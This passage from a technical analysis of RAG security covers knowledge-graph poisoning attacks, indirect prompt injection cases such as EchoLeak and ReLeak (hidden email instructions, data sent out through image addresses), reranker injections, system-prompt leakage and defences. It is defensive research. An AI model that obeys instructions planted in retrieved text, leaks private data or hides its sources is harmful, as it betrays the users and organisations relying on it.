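pick relation 3  → adds 6, 7, 8 (relation 2 would add only 6 and 7)
```

Two false relations are enough for all eight questions. The greedy method doesn't always find the smallest set, but with n questions, it picks at most about ln(n) + 1 times as many relations as necessary.

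For each relation it picks, the attacker plants text that states a competing one, here that Stuxnet uses technique B. The true relation stays in the graph, so the attacker also plants text that connects technique B to other entities, to make the false relation outrank the true one. Both relations start from Stuxnet, so their combined degrees differ only by the degrees of the two techniques. If technique A has five relations and technique B has six, the false relation has the higher combined degree. The supporting relations also give the generator more material about technique B.

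The graph may already contain accurate advice on defending against technique B, in which case the pipeline would give good advice about the wrong technique. A person who checks the countermeasures against their source would find that they match. The error is in the intermediate step that led the pipeline to technique B, and the answer might not mention that step.

GRAGPoison succeeded on 89.2% of the MuSiQue questions and 96.4% of the questions in a cyber-security set when the attacker used GPT-4o (2024). A defence based on trust scores reduced the success rate on MuSiQue to 45.7%.

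The untargeted success rate may overstate the attack's effect, because Liang and colleagues count any wrong answer as a success. If a pipeline already got 30% of the target questions wrong, an attack that changed nothing would have a success rate of 30%. Interpreting the result requires the error rate on the same questions without an attack, but the clean accuracy in the paper covers only questions that the attacker did not target. It's therefore unclear how much of the untargeted success the attack caused. The error rate without an attack could be substantial on MuSiQue, where a pipeline has to connect several facts.

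GRAGPoison also saves less planted text than the paper's headline figure of 68% may suggest. On one dataset, about geography, GRAGPoison used 104.7 tokens per question and PoisonedRAG used 154.2. The 68% matches the ratio of those two numbers, which is a saving of 32%. On MuSiQue the figures were 122.3 and 148.3, a saving of about 18%. The saving presumably depends on how many of the target questions share a relation, and an attacker targeting a single question would gain nothing from the sharing.

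In a later test, graph poisoning was no easier than text poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested both on a question-answering system for UK building regulations. The system used LightRAG, open-source software that retrieves from both text chunks and a graph. With five planted passages per target, a text attack in the style of PoisonedRAG succeeded on 33 of 150 targets, and a graph attack in the style of GRAGPoison succeeded on 22. The study's preregistered prediction was that the graph attack would succeed more often.

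These rates, 22% and 15%, are far below the others, probably partly because an attack counted as successful only if the answer contained the attacker's value, contained none of the correct values and was not a refusal. The gap of 11 targets is modest for a sample of 150, and the study covers one system in one subject. But it is one of the few studies in which one person ran both attacks on the same index with the same rules, and it does not support the idea that the graph is the weaker part.

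### A false history

Chen and colleagues' attack, KEPo, deals with a different problem, which is that a false claim clashes with the facts already in the graph. KEPo presents those facts as out of date instead of denying them.

For the travel policy, a KEPo document might describe how the company came to set a 60-day deadline, explain that auditors later found problems with late claims, and end with a new 10-day limit. Because the document includes the true figure, the extraction model connects the planted text to entities already in the graph. The generator then receives what looks like a sequence of events, and the natural reading is that the latest figure applies.

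To write such a document, the attacker first asks the pipeline the target question and notes the correct answer. A language model then invents a date or an authoritative source for the change, a false final fact, an earlier starting point, and transitions between them. One published example, on diagnosing rectal cancer, describes MRI and colonoscopy as standard practice, then cites an invented 2024 report in favour of PET scans.

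Chen and colleagues support the design with an argument about perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a new text Y that follows an existing text X, they define:

```
C-PPL(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/|Y|)
```

Here p is the probability the model assigns to Y after X, and |Y| is the number of tokens in Y. A 40-token false claim with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ has a conditional perplexity of 10. If a 40-token transition with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ is placed before the claim and makes it almost certain to follow, the whole 80-token text has a conditional perplexity of 10^(20/80), or about 1.8.

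The algebra is correct, but its most important premise, that the transition makes the false claim almost certain, is only assumed. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so adding any predictable text lowers it. Graph construction doesn't involve calculating perplexity, so the claim that less surprising text becomes better connected in the graph is a hypothesis.

The experiments are better evidence. Chen and colleagues rebuilt GRAGPoison from its published description and compared it with KEPo and PoisonedRAG. They planted five texts per question for PoisonedRAG and one per question for each of the other two attacks. The table shows success rates on MuSiQue and on a set of medical questions based on cancer guidelines.

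| Attack | MuSiQue: plain retrieval | MuSiQue: local search | MuSiQue: global search | Medical: local search | Medical: global search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 84.2% | 53.6% | 6.3% | 15.2% | 10.4% |
| GRAGPoison | 87.9% | 80.2% | 6.7% | 28.7% | 12.6% |
| KEPo | 85.2% | 83.2% | 10.3% | 63.2% | 43.3% |

KEPo is only slightly ahead of GRAGPoison on MuSiQue with local search, but succeeds more than twice as often as GRAGPoison on the medical questions. Global search resists all three attacks much better, particularly on MuSiQue. The tests used Nano-GraphRAG, a simplified version of GraphRAG whose global search picks a few top-ranked communities. The original by Edge and colleagues processes the community summaries in batches, so its resistance might differ.

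To account for clean errors, Chen and colleagues also report a conditional success rate, which counts only questions that the pipeline answered correctly before the attack. For GRAGPoison on MuSiQue with local search, the conditional rate is 77.8%, only slightly below the ordinary rate of 80.2%. For KEPo on the medical questions, the rate drops further, from 63.2% to 50.5%, because some of KEPo's successes were on questions that the pipeline answered incorrectly even without the attack.

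Chen and colleagues say that attacks on global search are weak because the small amount of planted text can't dominate the ranking of whole communities. Their retrieval figures for LightRAG don't quite fit that explanation. On the medical questions, the planted text reached the top ten results more often in global search (78.2%) than in local search (69.1%), yet the attack succeeded less often (42.5% against 57.4%). At least in LightRAG, much of the difference in success seems to arise after retrieval, perhaps because the generator receives more material that contradicts the false claim in global search.

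It's also uncertain how much of KEPo's success comes from the invented history. When Chen and colleagues removed both transitions from the documents, success on a set of story questions fell from 63.3% to 36.6% with LightRAG's local search. But removing the transitions also shortens the document, and in another of their experiments, success rose with length up to about 100 words. A control with the same number of words and no chronology would separate the two effects.

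A multi-target version of KEPo links several planted documents with invented relations between their most connected entities. The resulting larger community should rank higher in searches. Average success in GraphRAG's local search rose only from 72.2% to 73.1%.

### Editing text that is already there

GRAGPoison and KEPo add documents, whereas Wen and colleagues studied an attacker who only edits existing text. They tested a targeted attack, meant to produce a particular false answer, and a universal attack, meant to make the whole graph less useful.

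The targeted attack picks an entity from the question and looks for the community where a small edit should have the most influence. It gives each community that contains the entity a vulnerability score:

```
V = (1 + D) × (1 + C) / log(1 + L)
```

D is the entity's degree within the community, C is its betweenness centrality (how often the shortest path between two other entities runs through it), and L is the length of the community summary. A well-connected entity in a community with a short summary therefore scores highest.

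The attack then takes the entity's immediate neighbours and ranks the text chunks they came from. Half of a chunk's score depends on how central its entity is, 30% on how closely the chunk matches the question, and 20% on its emotional tone. GPT-4o rewrites the top chunks so that they support the false answer but still read naturally. Rewriting one chunk gave an average success rate of 55.8%, two gave 81.3%, and three gave 91.2%, with little gain from further edits.

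The best result was 93.1%, on *The Little Prince*. Wen and colleagues report it alongside an edit of 48 words out of 94,496, but that was the smallest edit for any question about the book, and the average was 155 words.

The total of 94,496 words also looks wrong. *The Little Prince* has roughly 17,000 words in English, so 94,496 is more likely to be the number of characters. In that case the edits are still small, but the smallest changed about 0.3% of the words and the average about 0.9%, not the 0.05% and 0.16% given in the paper.

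Wen and colleagues assume that the attacker has no access to the graph, but the vulnerability score requires degrees, centralities and the lengths of community summaries, all of which come from the graph. An attacker could build a substitute graph from the same public text, but they don't explain whether the attack does this, or how well a substitute would match the victim's graph. The match might be good if the pipeline indexes a single Wikipedia page, but if that page is one of 10,000 documents, the others would change the degrees and the communities. Chen and colleagues left this attack out of their comparison because they think it requires white-box access to the database.

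The universal attack doesn't need the graph, because it changes the words that connect mentions of the same thing. On the travel policy page, an attacker could change "it" to "the relevant document", or use a slightly different name for the Finance department in one paragraph. A person would still understand the page, but the extraction model may create a new entity or miss a relation. For each chunk, a language model proposes several such edits, and the attack uses the one that most changes the extracted entities and relations while keeping the meaning close to the original.

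Wen and colleagues applied this to the Wikipedia page on the Russo-Ukrainian War. They report that editing 60 of its 134,072 words reduced the accuracy of Microsoft's GraphRAG from 95% to 50% and that of LightRAG from 90% to 45%. Replacing words with synonyms, without regard to these connections, reduced accuracy only to 85% in both systems.

Both attacks were tested on very little material. Each graph came from a single document with only 20 to 30 questions, and the largest graph that Microsoft's software built had 347 entities. The accuracy figures for the universal attack are all multiples of five, which would fit a set of 20 questions. With 20 questions, a fall from 95% to 50% would mean nine more wrong answers. That is probably too many to be chance, but such a small set is a weak basis for a general estimate.

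The changes to the graph are harder to interpret. After the 60-word edit, only 56% of the original entities and 28% of the original relations remained. Wen and colleagues say this is because mentions of one entity split into several entities, which increases the total. But in their table, the number of entities fell from 347 to 327, and it also fell in the other three tests. The loss of about 270 relations from 60 edited words is also surprising.

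Some of the difference between the graphs may not come from the attack, since language models can extract different graphs from the same text. Comparing two graphs built from the unedited page would measure this variation. The drop in accuracy is stronger evidence of the attack's effect than the graph measurements, because the synonym edits also required rebuilding the graph but lowered accuracy much less.

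*LogicPoison* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also changes existing text, but by swapping entity names. Each swap replaces a name with another of the same type, such as a person with another person or a department with another department. The sentences stay grammatical and contain no unusual words.

Some of LogicPoison's swaps affect hubs, the entities that hold large parts of the graph together, and others affect the bridges that particular questions depend on. For example, to answer "Where is the office of the department that handles travel receipts?", a pipeline has to go from the receipts to Finance, then to Finance's office. If a swap connects the receipts to Legal, the pipeline finds the wrong office or none.

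Xiao and colleagues describe this as corrupting logical connections without injecting false content. The attacker doesn't have to invent a claim and argue for it, but a sentence that names Legal where it should name Finance is still false, and anyone who compared the page with an earlier version would see the change. The more important difference from GRAGPoison and KEPo is that LogicPoison mainly aims to break the path to the correct answer. This is more useful to an attacker who wants the system to fail than to one who wants employees to believe in a 10-day deadline.

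Results on larger indexes also suggest that small changes can be enough. *Hop-Decayed Influence* (2026) reports a 94.44% success rate for an attack that modified 49 of the 311,419 structures in an index built with HippoRAG2, another graph-based system. With Microsoft's GraphRAG, the attack needed 300 to 450 modifications, almost 5% of a much smaller total. The percentage of an index that an attacker has to change therefore depends heavily on how finely the software divides the text, so the absolute number is probably a better guide to the attacker's effort.

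### Checking the answer hop by hop

When a question needs several connected facts, the defender also has several places to check. *Defense Against Knowledge Poisoning Attack on GraphRAG* (Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha, 2026) proposes HoG-GRAG, a defence that sits between the retriever and the generator. It splits a question into an ordered series of smaller ones, each covering one step, or hop, between facts. The question about the office would become two questions, first which department handles travel receipts and then where that department is.

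HoG-GRAG checks each hop for inconsistencies. If the retrieved part of the graph connects the receipts to both Finance and Legal, the defence tries to identify the compromised relation and removes it, along with any compromised entities. If this leaves a gap, it adds only as much evidence as the question requires. The repair is local, so the generator still receives the rest of the retrieved material.

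Noughabi and colleagues report that this recovers much of the lost performance on multi-hop datasets and with several GraphRAG configurations. The approach is well suited to defending against GRAGPoison, because a competing relation creates a conflict that a check on a single hop could detect.

KEPo is likely to be harder to detect. Its documents contain both the old fact and the new one and explain why they differ, so a check for inconsistency might find them coherent. If an edit replaces the only mention of a fact, nothing in the graph conflicts with the new version. Questions about the themes of a whole collection, which GraphRAG was originally designed to answer, don't divide neatly into hops.

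The defence also works on the material retrieved for one question and doesn't correct the stored graph, so it has to detect the same false relation again each time the pipeline retrieves it.

### Why a corrupted graph persists

Suppose an employee notices the false 10-day deadline and changes the wiki page back to 60 days. A pipeline that retrieves chunks replaces the old chunks and their embeddings, so it retrieves the corrected text for the next question. In a GraphRAG pipeline, the correction has no effect until the indexing software runs again.

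Even then, correcting one sentence can require a lot of work. The extraction model has to process the changed chunk, and another call has to condense the descriptions of every entity that the chunk mentions, without the false claim. Because the relations may have changed, the algorithm has to look for communities again, and a model has to summarise those that differ. Liang and colleagues note that GraphRAG has to index the whole collection again after any change. *You Don’t Need Pre-Built Graphs for RAG* describes the number of tokens needed to build such graphs as overwhelming and also criticises the delay before updates take effect. A company therefore has good reason to rebuild its graph only occasionally, and a false relation can stay in use until the next rebuild.

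Some systems, including LightRAG, can add new documents to an existing graph without a full rebuild. This takes less computation, but adding the corrected page doesn't by itself remove what the false page contributed, so the graph might then contain both deadlines.

Removing a document can be just as difficult. One of the defences in He's study withheld text from any document that was not on an approved list. To test the effect on legitimate material, He took a genuine amendment to the building regulations off the list. The filter blocked the amendment's text chunks, but the amendment's wording still reached the generator through entity and relation descriptions for 14 of the 16 questions where He could measure this. Planted text reached the generator in the same way. The descriptions carried no record of which document they came from, so the filter could not check them against the list.

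Rebuilding the graph only helps if somebody has found and corrected the source, because the model will extract the same claim again if the false page is still in the collection. The source would be especially hard to find after the universal attack by Wen and colleagues, because the edited sentences aren't obviously false and the resulting wrong answers span many different subjects.

*You Don't Need Pre-Built Graphs for RAG* avoids storing a graph. Its system, LogicRAG, splits each question into smaller problems when it arrives, works out which depend on the answers to others, and retrieves text for them in that order. A false page can still mislead LogicRAG, but once someone corrects the page, no stored graph has to be rebuilt.

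## Instructions hidden in retrieved text

Unlike a planted false fact, an injected instruction changes the model's task. Suppose an attacker leaves the 60-day deadline on the travel policy page alone but adds a sentence asking any software that reads the page to send employees with expenses questions to an outside website. The deadline is still correct, but the assistant may now direct staff to the attacker's site.

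### How a sentence comes to act as an instruction

Developers train language models to follow instructions on examples that pair a request with a response that fulfils it. A model trained this way recognises a request mostly by its wording and its position in the text, and neither is good evidence of who wrote it. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* notes that most models have no mechanism for distinguishing a user's instructions from those in the system prompt. Most also have no mechanism for distinguishing instructions in retrieved passages, so a request on a wiki page can look much like one in the developer's template.

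Tran and colleagues distinguish between using a planted document as misleading evidence and using it to carry instructions. The difference matters in practice because true passages can outweigh a false one. If four passages give 60 days and one gives 10, the generator may be more likely to answer 60. An instruction to disregard the other passages can cancel the effect of that majority.

NVIDIA illustrates this with an application that answers questions about people's favourite books. A single planted entry states that all other information is out of date and that everyone's favourite is *The Divine Comedy*. When a user asks about Sonia Young, the model receives both her real preference, Sherlock Holmes, and the planted entry, and returns *The Divine Comedy*. The example is an illustration rather than a measured test.

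An instruction can also have effects beyond the subject of its page. A false deadline spoils answers about the deadline, but an instruction can affect anything the model is able to do, including how it handles other people's documents. Fact-checking the page may not help, since a request is neither true nor false. The distinction between false claims and instructions is not always clear, though, as the suffixes in InceptionRAG showed.

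### What an injection achieves at each stage

The retriever and the reranker either drop a passage or pass it on word for word. This is usually true even when the reranker is a language model, because it outputs only passage numbers and the software copies the original text. The query rewriter, the entity extractor and the summariser write new text, so they may drop an instruction, paraphrase it, or copy it intact.

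Paraphrasing can turn an injected instruction into an attacker's claim presented as fact. If a summary states that the travel policy directs employees to an outside claims website, the generator no longer receives an instruction, but it may well repeat the address. The summary also looks like the pipeline's own output, so a later stage has less basis for flagging it.

The query rewriter normally reads only the question and the earlier conversation, so a document author can reach it only indirectly. If an earlier answer quoted the poisoned page, or the employee pasted an email into the chat, the next rewriting call includes that text. A successful injection then controls the search, and might make the retriever look for the attacker's other documents or for confidential files unrelated to the question. The rewriter in the expenses example returns a single line, which is enough to misdirect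 the search but leaves little room to pass a long instruction to later stages.

The entity extractor reads every chunk during indexing, before any user submits a query. An instruction in a chunk could make the extractor leave out the 60-day deadline or invent a relation under the exact name of a trusted entity. The injection can directly falsify only the output for its own chunk, but merging can then attach that output to a widely used entity.

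The summariser receives the extractor's descriptions instead of the original page. An instruction hidden in the page reaches it only if the extractor copies the wording into a description, so the summariser is harder for an outsider to attack. A successful injection into the summariser could add or remove a fact in a community summary, which would affect every question that uses the summary.

An injection into the reranker can determine which passages go on to the generator. An injection that reaches the generator can make it give a false answer, refuse to answer, hide a source, or reveal the internal prompt. If the generator can call tools, such as a calendar or a mail program, the injection may also cause actions that nobody requested.

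### Instructions aimed at the reranker

In *The Ranking Blind Spot*, Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested injections into general language models instructed to rerank passages. Such rerankers usually use one of three methods. In pairwise ranking, the model picks the more relevant of two passages. In setwise ranking, it picks the most relevant of several, and in listwise ranking, it orders a whole list.

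Qian and colleagues recorded the model's normal ranking, then added an instruction and a marker (an unusual string of characters) to a passage the model had judged less relevant and ran the ranking again. One version of the attack replaces the ranking task with a search for the marker, so the model ignores relevance. The other keeps the task but redefines relevance so that the marker counts more than anything else.

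The table shows how often the altered passage won on questions from TREC-DL 2019, a standard test for web search. Winning means beating the other passage in pairwise ranking, being chosen by the model in setwise ranking, and ranking first in listwise ranking. Most figures come from about 4,000 trials each.

| Model | Pairwise: new task / new criteria | Setwise: new task / new criteria | Listwise: new task / new criteria |
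|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% / 26.8% | 71.6% / 61.7% | 20.0% / 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.4% / 95.1% | 92.1% / 96.7% | 52.0% / 97.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99.1% / 91.6% | 95.6% / 91.2% | 45.3% / 96.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.6% / 71.0% | 97.7% / 91.4% | 94.9% / 97.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 98.0% / 100.0% | 98.3% / 100.0% | 59.3% / 99.9% |

Replacing the task works best in pairwise ranking and usually much less well on lists. One likely reason is that the injected text specifies a single-letter answer, which fits a choice between two passages but not an ordered list. An attacker therefore needs some knowledge of how the victim's reranker works. Redefining relevance fits any format, so an attacker could do it without that knowledge.

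A passage has to win several comparisons to climb in a pairwise reranker's ranking. Suppose the altered passage starts in tenth place and has to beat five others in a row to enter the top five. If the results were independent, a 98% success rate per comparison would give it a 90% chance (0.98⁵), and a 27% rate would give it about 0.1%. The results probably aren't independent, because every comparison includes the same injected text, but small differences near the top of the table still matter less than the gap between 27% and 90%.

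Qian and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more vulnerable. The two Qwen models fit that pattern, but Gemma doesn't fit it consistently. An attack that redefines relevance in pairwise ranking succeeded less often on the larger Gemma model (71.0%) than on the smaller one (91.6%), with a similar drop on the TREC-DL 2020 questions. The paper names GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B as examples of strong and vulnerable models, but its main results include GPT-4.1-mini rather than GPT-4.1, and no Llama model. A model must follow instructions well before it can follow the attacker's, so the conclusion is plausible for the weakest models, but size seems to predict vulnerability poorly among the others.

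The study put the altered passages straight into the reranker's input, so it does not show how many would get through retrieval. It also tested no defences. Even so, it suggests that the encouraging reranking results from Nie and colleagues may not extend to general language models, because those results came from dedicated scoring models, which had no sorting instructions for an attacker to override. A company that replaces a dedicated model with a general one may get better rankings, but it also gives anyone who writes a document another prompt in which to place instructions.

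### From hidden web text to EchoLeak

Early work on prompt injection concerned users who typed the attack themselves. In 2022, Perez and Ribeiro described two kinds: goal hijacking, which makes a model perform the attacker's task, and prompt leaking, which makes it reveal hidden instructions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) then showed that the attacker can be someone other than the user. According to the summary in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), hidden text on a web page caused a chatbot to override its system's rules. In one of the 2023 demonstrations, such text made Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search assistant, try to trick users into giving up personal information.

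These were demonstrations on models that are now several generations old. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a more thorough case because researchers traced the whole path from one document to stolen data in a widely used product. Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's emails, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Security, a company that sold protection for AI systems, found the flaw in January 2025. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives their own account, and the case study by Reddy and Gujral relies heavily on it. The path looked like this:

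```
outside email → employee's mailbox → retriever → generator
→ image address containing private data → attacker's server
```

The attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email with no malware. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions before they reached the model, but the email got past it because the instructions read like a request to the employee and never mentioned AI.

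The retriever then had to select the email. Most of the attacks on retrieval described earlier depend on knowing the target question, but Aim's researchers didn't need to know it. They used a technique Ravia calls RAG spraying. They wrote a long email in many sections, gave each a heading on a subject employees often ask about, such as onboarding or leave, and repeated the instructions in every one. After chunking, the email occupied many positions on the embedding map instead of one, and each chunk still contained the instructions.

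Ravia also considered a more elaborate version, in which the attacker misspells words or adds random characters so that copies of the same instruction have embeddings that are far apart. With one OpenAI embedding model, these changes reduced the similarity between a text and its altered copy to as little as 0.7, and he expected a language model to understand both. The researchers didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, so they used the headings instead.

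After Copilot retrieved the email, the generator received it together with the employee's question and her private material. The email's instructions were to find the most sensitive information in that material and put it in a web address. Ravia calls this a scope violation, because text from outside the organisation made the model use data from inside it without the user's consent.

The attacker still had to get the data out of Copilot. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them. An ordinary link needs a click, so the researchers had Copilot present the address as an image, which a browser loads automatically. Copilot's web page allowed images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other addresses on request, and that service passed the data to the attacker's server.

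The email also contained an instruction to its reader never to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot did not list the email among its sources. The employee might have seen a good answer to her question and what looked like a broken image. Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because she did not have to open the email or follow a link, although she did have to ask a question that led Copilot to retrieve the email.

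Microsoft confirmed the flaw in a public record in June 2025. The copy in Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft had already deployed a fix on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to do anything. It reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages from reaching Copilot in certain contexts. Neither Reddy and Gujral nor Ravia give a success rate, so it isn't clear how reliably the attack worked.

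### The same weakness in 2026

In 2026 the same research team, by then part of the security company Cato Networks, reported three more zero-click attacks on Copilot that begin with an email (Simonovich, 2026, *ReLeak*). Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* traces them to the same cause as before: Copilot could not reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions. Microsoft's classifier failed again, and according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Copilot did not follow blunt commands in an email but did follow instructions that resembled legitimate requests.

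The attacks now used different routes to get the data out. One attack put the data in an image address that Bing, Microsoft's search engine, fetched. Another had Copilot create a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file with the data inside a link, which Microsoft's background services later opened, even after the chat had ended. The last one used Copilot's tool for running code. Microsoft's documentation described that tool as cut off from the internet, but the researchers found ways around the block.

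Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and by its account Microsoft fixed them between 17 September and 15 November. It knew of no affected customers. When the report came out in December, only the flaw in the code tool had a full public record, with a severity score of 8.6. EchoLeak therefore remains the better documented case, and ReLeak is mainly useful as evidence of the earlier fix's limits. That fix seems to have blocked particular routes for leaking data without stopping the model from following instructions in an email.

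Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes a similar sequence with ChatGPT. Researchers at the security company Radware used an email to make ChatGPT send out private data inside web addresses. OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from altering any address it opened. One of the researchers got around this by supplying a ready-made address for every letter and digit, which ChatGPT opened in the order that spelled out the data. OpenAI fixed that in December 2025.

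An attacker may not need a web address to extract data. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) reports an attack that hid instructions in the description of a calendar invitation. When the user asked Google's assistant about her schedule, it wrote a summary of her private meetings into a new calendar event, which the attacker could read in many company set-ups. The data leaked through an ordinary feature working as intended, which is harder to remove than a badly filtered link. Google has since fixed the flaw.

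Instructions can also reach Copilot from outside retrieved documents. In Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), the instruction was part of a link to Copilot's search page, and the victim had to click it. A defence that checks only documents would have missed this attack. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists the flaw as fully mitigated and never exploited.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

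NVIDIA recommends sanitising whatever enters the collection, much as developers do against SQL injection, and suggests this can prevent stored injections. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre doubts that the comparison with SQL holds. Which view is right depends partly on the data. If a field should contain only a book title, software can limit its length and reject anything that doesn't look like a title. An email has no such format, and the one in EchoLeak read like something a colleague might send. Guard models that try to detect injected instructions have the same difficulty.

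Marking outside text is an alternative that takes little work. Software labels all such text, and the system prompt includes an instruction never to follow commands inside the labels. Reddy and Gujral recommend this against attacks like EchoLeak but don't measure how well it works. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft measured it in 2024, with a method called spotlighting. An attacker can imitate the closing label, so they also tried placing a special character between all the words of the outside text, and encoding the text so that it no longer looks like ordinary language. Attack success fell from more than 50% to less than 2%, with little effect on normal tasks. Encoding worked well with GPT-4, but the weaker GPT-3.5 made more mistakes with encoded text. Both models are now old, and the tests didn't include attacks designed to beat the marking.

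Marking also requires a record of where each piece of text came from. A chunk from an email is easy to trace, but in the LightRAG system that He tested, entity descriptions carried no record of their source documents, so the software could not have marked only the untrusted ones. It could mark every description as outside text, but then the label would not distinguish the company's own rules from text written by a stranger.

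Suppliers can also train a model to rank instructions by source, with the developer's first, the user's next and retrieved text last. *SecAlign* (2025) does this with pairs of responses to inputs that contain an injection. One response fulfils the real request, the other obeys the injection, and training makes the first more likely. The method reduced the success rate of various injections to below 10%, and the models remained about as useful as before on general tests.

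Ignoring instructions in retrieved text makes a model safer but less useful, and those tests may not capture all of the lost usefulness. For example, an engineer who asks a pipeline to apply the steps in a runbook wants it to follow the retrieved instructions. A model that follows such instructions only on request has to judge which ones the request covers.

Marking and training both make a model less likely to follow instructions hidden in retrieved text, but neither rules it out. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences tested.

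A stricter approach assumes that the model will sometimes obey an injection and limits what it can do. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues divide the work between two models. A planning model sees the user's request but no retrieved text, and writes a short program. A reading model processes the retrieved text but can't call any tools. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to email the receipts deadline to her manager. In simplified form, the program might be:

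```
passages = search("travel receipts deadline")
deadline = reader(passages, "deadline in days")
send_email(to = manager, text = deadline)
```

An instruction on the wiki page can't add a step or change the recipient, because the planning model fixed both before any model read the page. The software also tracks the source of each value and checks it against a policy before calling a tool. A rule against sending internal data to outside addresses could have blocked the last steps of EchoLeak if it had also covered images in answers. On AgentDojo, a set of tasks for assistants that use tools, the system completed 77% of tasks, while a system without the protection completed 84%.

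Separating planning from reading is likely to be more limiting when the plan has to depend on what the documents contain. If a runbook determines which command comes next, the planning model can't write the whole program without reading the runbook. The separation also protects actions better than answers. An injected instruction could still make the reading model return 10 instead of 60, and the program would then message the correct manager but give the wrong deadline.

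## How internal prompts leak

An injection can make a model disclose its instructions as well as disobey them. Prompt leakage happens when someone reconstructs all or part of an internal prompt from the system's output. Most measurements concern an application's system prompt and an attacker who types messages to the application. Much less is known about the other prompts in a pipeline.

### What counts as a leak

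*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes leaks that are verbatim, near-verbatim and equivalent in meaning. The expenses assistant's system prompt tells it to "refer the employee to Finance" if the passages don't contain the answer. Printing those words is a verbatim leak, "Send the employee to Finance" is near-verbatim, and "I pass questions I can't answer to the finance team" is equivalent in meaning.

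Nayan and colleagues use the first four scores below. The last comes from *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which also uses semantic similarity.

| Score | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Whether the reconstructed text is identical to the prompt | One changed word counts as no leak |
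| Substring match | Whether the whole prompt appears somewhere in the output | Misses partial leaks and paraphrases |
| ROUGE-L | How many words the two texts share in the same order | Misses most paraphrases and translations |
| Semantic similarity | How close the embeddings of the two texts are | Can be fairly high for texts that only share a subject |
| Prompt leaking similarity | How much of the prompt the output reveals, as rated by a language model from 1 to 10 | Depends on the judgement of that model |

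"Refer the employee to Finance" and "send the employee to Finance" share four of their five words in the same order, so they score 0.8 on ROUGE-L but 0 on exact match.

The choice of score can change the conclusion. Nayan and colleagues tested a defence that removes copied prompt text from the model's output. Against PLeak, an automated attack that searches for effective queries, it reduced exact match on Qwen 2.5 from 0.95 to 0.11, but semantic similarity only from 0.99 to 0.61. Yang and colleagues found that similarity scores can also overstate a leak, because some models revealed little of the prompt but explained at length why they refused to disclose it.

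### Why a model repeats its instructions

Users often ask models to copy, translate or summarise earlier text, and the system prompt is part of that text. A developer can add a sentence that forbids disclosure, but it is only one more instruction competing with the user's request. A request to translate or reformat the system prompt also looks like an ordinary editing task.

Yang and colleagues looked for the cause in attention, the mechanism that determines how much weight each earlier token has when a model produces the next one. They tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all small models from before 2025, and defined a defence attention ratio:

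```
DAR = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)
```

A_def is the average attention to the tokens of the instruction that forbids disclosure, and A_adv is the average attention to the tokens of the attacker's query. The ratio is A_def / (A_def + A_adv), so values of 0.01 and 0.04 give 0.2. Successful attacks tended to have lower ratios than failed ones, starting from the first word of the answer. Yang and colleagues call this attention drift.

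They attribute it partly to the softmax function, which turns raw attention scores into weights and enlarges small differences between them. In Llama-2-7B, 1.54% of the attack tokens had a score of zero or more, and those scores averaged 0.335. For the defensive tokens, the figures were 1.39% and 0.242. If only tokens scoring zero or more mattered, the attack would get about a fifth more weight, which seems too little to explain why the defensive instruction received almost no attention in their example of a successful attack. Zero is also an arbitrary cut-off, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

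The ratio doesn't show that attention causes the leak either. A model might attend more to a request because it is about to comply with it. Yang and colleagues built a defence that raises attention to the defensive instruction, and it reduced leaks. But its training also rewarded refusals directly, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

### More ways out of a pipeline

A pipeline has several internal prompts, and their text can leak at even more points. It is unclear how often this happens, but how the stages work determines the possible routes.

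Internal prompts can leak through intermediate outputs. If a user gets the query rewriter to return its own instructions as the rewritten question, the generator receives them and may quote them in its reply. Some interfaces also display the search query, which would show the instructions directly. A document author could try something similar with the entity extractor in a GraphRAG pipeline. If an instruction on a wiki page made the extractor copy its prompt into an entity description, the graph would store that description, and a later question could retrieve it.

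Error messages and logs can expose a prompt without any attack on the model. If the reranker returns a sentence where the software expects a list of numbers, a badly written error message might include the whole failed request, with the filled-in template. Developers also often log complete model calls to trace faults, and anyone with access to those logs can read every prompt.

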